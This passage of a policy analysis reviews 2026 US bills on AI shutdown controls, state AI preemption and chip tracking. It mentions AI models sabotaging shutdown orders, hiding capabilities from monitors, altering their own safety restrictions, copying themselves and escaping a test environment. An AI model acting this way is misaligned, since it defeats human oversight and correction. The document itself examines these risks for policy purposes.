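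**Shutdown abilities.** Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The sponsors say companies would also have to be able to slow a system down, but the text only tells CISA to consider requiring that, along with other partial steps such as disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. CISA's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would be due after 180 days, three months later than the binding rule. The bill doesn't require companies to test their shutdown controls, and the government would have to verify a shutdown only after ordering one.

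Lieu's bill would give a company 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, compared with 72 hours for safety incidents under the FRONTIER Act. That is slow for a bill about emergencies, because the government may need the report to know whether it has grounds to act. The bill would exempt the reports from federal and state public records laws, the only place where it expressly overrides state law.

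There are four kinds of covered incident:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

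Only the deaths-or-damage category requires any harm. The loss-of-control category is so broad that a minor failure by an AI customer service agent might fit it. Companies could end up reporting many trivial events.

**Emergency orders.** If the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary could order the company to act. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, and the Secretary would report to Congress. Lieu describes the response as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." The bill's text is looser, requiring an order to be "proportionate." It sets no end date for an order, while the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders expire.

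**Appeals and fines.** A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for violations, or $20 million a day for defying an order. Minor violations would not count if the company fixed them within 30 days.

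The bill's biggest gap is that it lets the Secretary act only after an incident, not on evidence of risk alone. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a broader power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm." Some of the incidents the bill covers, such as a model hiding what it can do, might come early enough to serve as a warning. But if CISA learned that a released model could help an amateur take down a power grid, and the model had never disobeyed or concealed anything, the bill would give the Secretary no power to order it offline.

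That is close to what happened in June. Researchers found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but nothing in the public accounts amounts to a covered incident. The government would probably have had to use export controls again, even though the press release says the bill addresses that case. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would suit that case better, because that power depends on imminent catastrophic risk.

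### Three hard cases

The Hugging Face break-in may not count as a covered incident either. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing," and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside such a test. The government could argue that the test ended when the models got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as done "in a controlled environment." OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running and was at least "other structured testing," which the bill doesn't define. Both readings are plausible, and an emergency law should be clearer. CISA couldn't fix this by rule, because its power to update definitions does not extend to covered incidents. Congress could fix it by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

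The text is also unclear about whether the bill covers powerful models that a company keeps for its own use. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, and the press release refers to "a deployed AI model." But the third-party condition appears in the definition of a covered entity, while covered technology is defined only by computing cost. A company that qualifies through one product could therefore have to maintain the ability to shut down its unreleased models too. A lab with no customers would have no obligations, however capable its model. Models can be dangerous before release. In October OpenAI halted some internal work with an unreleased model after tests suggested that it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own.

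Models with public weights are the hardest case because a developer can turn off its own servers but can't reach the copies that other people have downloaded. Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect these open-weight models, according to *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. He called them "a difficult problem" and left open the possibility of adding them to an alert system later.

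The text has no such exemption. A company that earned enough from hosting an open-weight model would have to be able to shut down its own service. A company that only published the weights for download would probably not be covered, because a download is not much like a hosted service. Better drafting would not help much, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. Any effective control has to come before publication, but Lieu stresses that his bill doesn't slow companies down as they build their models.

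### Supporters and critics

Five AI safety and policy groups endorsed the bill: the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called it a great step but said that addressing the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI will take more work. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that developers who can stop their agents will win customers who need reliable control. Bhargava supports this point, saying that some companies already ask AI vendors for such controls in their contracts.

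The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. As they describe it, the poll asked whether companies should be required to have this capability, so it is poor evidence that voters want the government to be able to use it.

Some conservatives worry about how the government would use this power. Charles (2026) warned in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that officials could shut down AI "on a whim." That goes too far, given the required finding, the consultation and the court review. But the criticism has some merit, because the loss-of-control category doesn't require any harm and an order can last indefinitely. Limiting how long orders last and requiring officials to give the company written reasons would address much of the criticism.

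The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismissed the rogue AI scenarios behind the bill as good science fiction that makes bad policy. Since July, the scenario of a model escaping a test has been hard to dismiss. The danger in the headline deserves more attention, because suddenly turning off a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could hurt people. The bill directs CISA to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but it doesn't expressly require the Secretary to weigh that disruption before each order.

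Others doubt that a switch would work. Semafor notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable off switches. The company couldn't shut down a copy on someone else's computer, just as it couldn't shut down a downloaded open-weight model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a more ambitious idea from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would stop working without valid authorization. Today's versions would need stronger protection against tampering, and every country with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate.

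Foreign governments may object as well. The day before Lieu introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu's bill would write a kill switch into law and would also give foreign governments published rules for its use, which they lacked in June.

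### Where the bill stands

H.R. 9917 was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and there is no sign of a markup. No senator appears to have introduced a companion bill.

On September 16, the Senate blocked a different "kill switch" bill, the AI Emergency Button Act from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Kennedy's bill would require a switch but let the companies decide when to use it. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). That objection is weaker against Lieu's bill, whose cost and revenue conditions would exclude most medical software. A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety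 bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends. "It can be done in a lame duck session," he told Bloomberg Government. That looks unlikely, given that Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September, then signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of the leading AI companies. Lieu will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January, when he joins the House majority's leadership. He could then rewrite the testing exclusion, which the incidents since July have made hard to defend.

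## Don Beyer's defense of state AI laws and Bill Foster's chip-tracking bill

Beyer's main AI bill of 2026 would protect the states' power to regulate AI companies, but contains no rules for those companies itself. Foster's main bill deals with the chips used to train and run AI models. Smugglers have been moving these chips to China despite US export controls. Beyer's bill has not advanced, while Foster's could become law within weeks.

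### The GUARDRAILS Act

Beyer introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, H.R. 8031, in March 2026 to cancel the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Beyer's *GUARDRAILS Act* (2025), drafted the day after the order, has one operative sentence, under which the order "shall have no force or effect" and agencies may not spend federal money to carry it out. The spending ban would stop the Justice Department from paying lawyers to sue states under the order.

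But the bill would leave agencies with the powers they had before the order. The Justice Department could already sue a state over a law it considered unconstitutional, so it could try to bring the same cases without citing the order. A president could also sign a similar order under a new title. A ban on specific actions, such as withholding broadband money because of a state's AI laws, would be harder to get around.

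Doris Matsui, Ted Lieu, Sara Jacobs and April McClain Delaney led the bill with Beyer. His office's release, *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, lists 29 more cosponsors, including Foster. All of them are Democrats, although Beyer had said in December that he was exploring options with both parties. Brian Schatz of Hawaii took up the companion bill in the Senate.

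There is no known committee action on H.R. 8031, and it will lapse in January. The new Democratic House could pass it, but President Trump would presumably veto a repeal of his own order. Democrats might do better to put the spending ban into a government funding bill, which he would find harder to veto.

### Beyer's case against the order

Beyer made two arguments on the day Trump signed the order. The first, in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (Beyer, 2025), is that blocking state laws "through federal coercion" likely violates the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government.

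The argument doesn't work well against the order's lawsuits, because the federal government may ask a court to strike down a state law. It works better against the threat to broadband money. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid by threatening to take away all their Medicaid funding, which was more than a tenth of a typical state's budget. But in 1987 the Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The broadband grants are much smaller than Medicaid funding, so a court might well call the threat pressure rather than coercion.

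Matsui made a stronger objection, that the order holds hostage money Congress provided to connect Americans to broadband. The President generally can't attach conditions to federal grants without authorization from Congress, however small the grants are.

Beyer's second argument is that a moratorium on state laws makes action by Congress less likely, which he called the order's "unstated goal." He has a point, because companies that face many state laws have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single standard, and they lose that reason if the state laws disappear. But the order hasn't stopped Congress from trying. The White House sent Congress a proposal for a federal law in March, and Obernolte and Trahan have since produced their two texts.

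The White House argues that a patchwork of state rules stifles innovation and hurts start-ups. In 2025, 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by MeriTalk. A small company that sells hiring software nationwide, with fewer lawyers than Google, could struggle to follow several different laws. The count exaggerates the problem, however, because many state AI laws cover narrow matters such as deepfakes or a state's own use of AI. The March proposal would exempt some state laws, including ones that protect children and consumers, but it recommends a "minimally burdensome national standard." Beyer's office replied that the proposal lacked clear, enforceable safeguards.

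### What preemption Beyer might accept

Beyer opposes preempting state AI laws without federal safeguards, but his wording does not rule out preemption once those safeguards exist. He said in March that states must keep their power to act "until federal action ensures safe and responsible AI development, deployment, and use." In both of his statements, he attacks the administration for removing state protections without replacing them.

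Beyer hasn't said what should happen to state laws afterward. "Until" could mean that a good federal law should replace them, or only that they would be less urgently needed. Lieu has said much more clearly that he wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. Beyer has made no known public statement on the Great American AI Act or the FRONTIER Act, so counting him for or against Obernolte's approach would be a guess.

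### Beyer's transparency bill and his views on risk

Beyer's own proposal for regulating developers is the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. A foundation model is a large model trained on a wide range of data that people can adapt to many uses. Beyer introduced the bill in December 2023 with Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who has since left Congress. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what companies disclose about these models, including where the training data came from, what the models' limitations are, and whether companies collect the data users enter.

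That version lapsed in January 2025, and no version has become law. The disclosures would help copyright owners find out whether a company had trained on their work and help researchers look for sources of bias, but the bill wouldn't require a company to fix anything. Beyer wanted a federal duty to disclose, while Obernolte's June draft offered only a pilot program on documentation.

In March 2026 Beyer listed algorithmic bias, data privacy and consumer protection as the serious risks that states were addressing. By September his emphasis had changed. He led a bipartisan group of House members calling for immediate regulation amid concern over cyberattacks and national security, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026). The July break-in at Hugging Face probably contributed to that change, but Beyer was already worried about extreme risks in 2023, when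 he joined Lieu in sponsoring the bill on AI and nuclear weapons.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China but has little ability to track a chip after its first sale. Foster described one case in a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025). Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, inspected a data center in Singapore and found everything in order. When inspectors came back a week or two later, the building was empty.

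The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group that supports the bill, estimates in *The Chip Security Act* that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. Nobody can count smuggled chips precisely, but the existence of smuggling is no longer in dispute. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to Fortune. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled," as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

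Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) in the House on May 15, 2025. Foster co-led the bill, and Lieu was among the first cosponsors. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican with whom Foster says he agrees on "approximately nothing," had introduced the Senate version a week earlier.

*Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, describes the bill's original requirements. Before export, a high-end chip would need a way to verify its location. Exporters would have to report credible information that someone had diverted a chip, including a change in its location. The Commerce Department would gain the power to check for itself that exported chips were where they should be and would study stronger security features.

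The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, after changing it in the industry's favor. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the two versions:

- Commerce would have a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips, up from 180 days.
- The mechanism could be a timed signal, but it could also be a periodic on-site audit or inventory. Commerce would decide which methods count.
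- The study of stronger features would be due after two years instead of one. Commerce could then take up to two more years to require any of them, and it would no longer have to.
- Companies would have to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering. Commerce would have a year to write that rule, also up from 180 days.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, rightly notes that the text calls the audits "periodic" but doesn't require them to be unannounced. A smuggler could have the chips in place for the inspection and move them afterward, as in Foster's Singapore story. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits or by choosing signals over audits.

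### How a signal can limit a chip's distance

Location verification by signal works because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves its identity, and sends the answer back. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Malaysia or on Sumatra, but not in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point.

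The real distance is usually shorter than the limit. Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and the chip itself take time to respond. A smuggler can add delay on purpose, which makes the chip look farther away. But a smuggler can't make it look nearer, because no signal can outrun light and the chip can't prepare an answer to a random number it hasn't yet received. (Radio and laser links through air or space are about 50% faster than fiber. A cautious inspector would therefore set the limit at 1,500 km, which still rules out mainland China.)

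The method is more precise when the server is closer to the chip. Foster proposes putting a trusted device inside the data center. A response within 10 microseconds would place a chip within a mile of the device, and he thinks a locked-down iPhone wired into the building's network could check the chips one at a time. The CAIS Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. That requires a round trip of less than a millisecond, so the server has to be fairly near. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects only country-level accuracy, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Even that would be a big improvement, because Commerce could see which chips to investigate first.

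A single server can't determine a chip's direction, though several servers can narrow down its location. A slow response doesn't prove smuggling, because the network may just be congested. An unplugged or offline chip doesn't respond. If someone extracted the chip's secret key, another device near the server could respond in the chip's place.

The method also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia, and every chip there would pass the test. Huang told senators that identifying the final users is "a real problem" for Nvidia when its chips pass through intermediaries. A separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act, deals with this kind of remote access.

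### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster says Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review.

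Nvidia's later actions are better evidence than Foster's recollection. On November 30 the company said that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center chips, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. This requirement makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that location checks are infeasible. But the rule covers only some buyers, and the company could drop it at any time. Huang also admitted that some customers and countries might refuse the tool.

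Nvidia's other main objection is about security, as it says its chips should have "no backdoors," "no kill switches" and "no spyware." Fears about such features can reduce its sales. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an article reporting that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips.

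The CAIS Action Fund replies that software that times signals couldn't turn off a chip or read the data on it, and that companies would hold the location data unless they had something to report. That is a good answer to the concern about spyware, but the group goes too far when it says the bill forbids kill switches. Under the text it quotes, nobody may read the bill "as requiring" them, so a company could still install one. Nvidia also has reason to see tracking as a first step, because Foster openly wants chips that stop working without a license.

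Trade groups also warn that tracking would make American chips less competitive. Supporters argue that the government could allow more exports to countries with a smuggling risk if it could check where the chips went. That's plausible, but the bill doesn't require Commerce to approve any additional exports. The groups also warn that tracking can't work in data centers cut off from the internet, a problem the bill's audit option deals with.

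### The route through the defense bill

Congress may pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders agreed to include it and two other chip bills, and on December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that leaders could release the full text within days.

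Both chambers still have to pass that text, and Trump has to sign it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a different chip export measure removed from the defense bill. Doing so again would be harder now that its chief executive has acknowledged the smuggling on national television and the company has said it wants Congress to set limits on exports.

### Foster's views on licensing, AI risk and preemption

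Foster sees chips as the main way to control who gets powerful AI. In his 2025 talk, he imagined that everyone had the software for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The number of copies each country could run would then depend on its computing power. He told Reuters that Chinese work on AGI using large arrays of chips would be "as immediate as nuclear technology."

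Location checks would alert the government to a stolen chip but wouldn't stop the thief from using it. Foster therefore wants every advanced chip to need a license that expires, perhaps after six months. Each time a chip started up, it would check its license using a trusted internal clock, and it wouldn't run without a valid license. He first planned to put this requirement into the 2025 bill, which ended up with only a study of further security features. He now intends to introduce a separate licensing bill in 2027.

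Foster's plan has technical problems, some of which he admits. A chip's startup checks would have to be impossible to bypass, and he found conflicting signs in Nvidia's manuals about whether a debugging mode bypasses them. The political problem is bigger, since whoever issues the licenses could shut down data centers around the world. Foster doesn't want Trump, or any single government, to have that power. He suggests splitting the licensing key among six democracies that control parts of the chip supply chain, so that any four could issue a license together and any three could block one.

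Foster hopes governments will use license renewals to make companies report what they are doing with their chips. He also hopes international AI safety meetings will come to "mean something" by setting the conditions for a license. His plan is more ambitious than anything in Obernolte's or Lieu's bills, but it would be useless against models small enough to run on ordinary computers, and it assumes that China won't soon make enough good chips of its own.

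Foster cosponsored the GUARDRAILS Act, but there is no known detailed statement from him on when federal law should override state AI laws. His chip-tracking bill doesn't show his position either, because export controls are already a federal responsibility.
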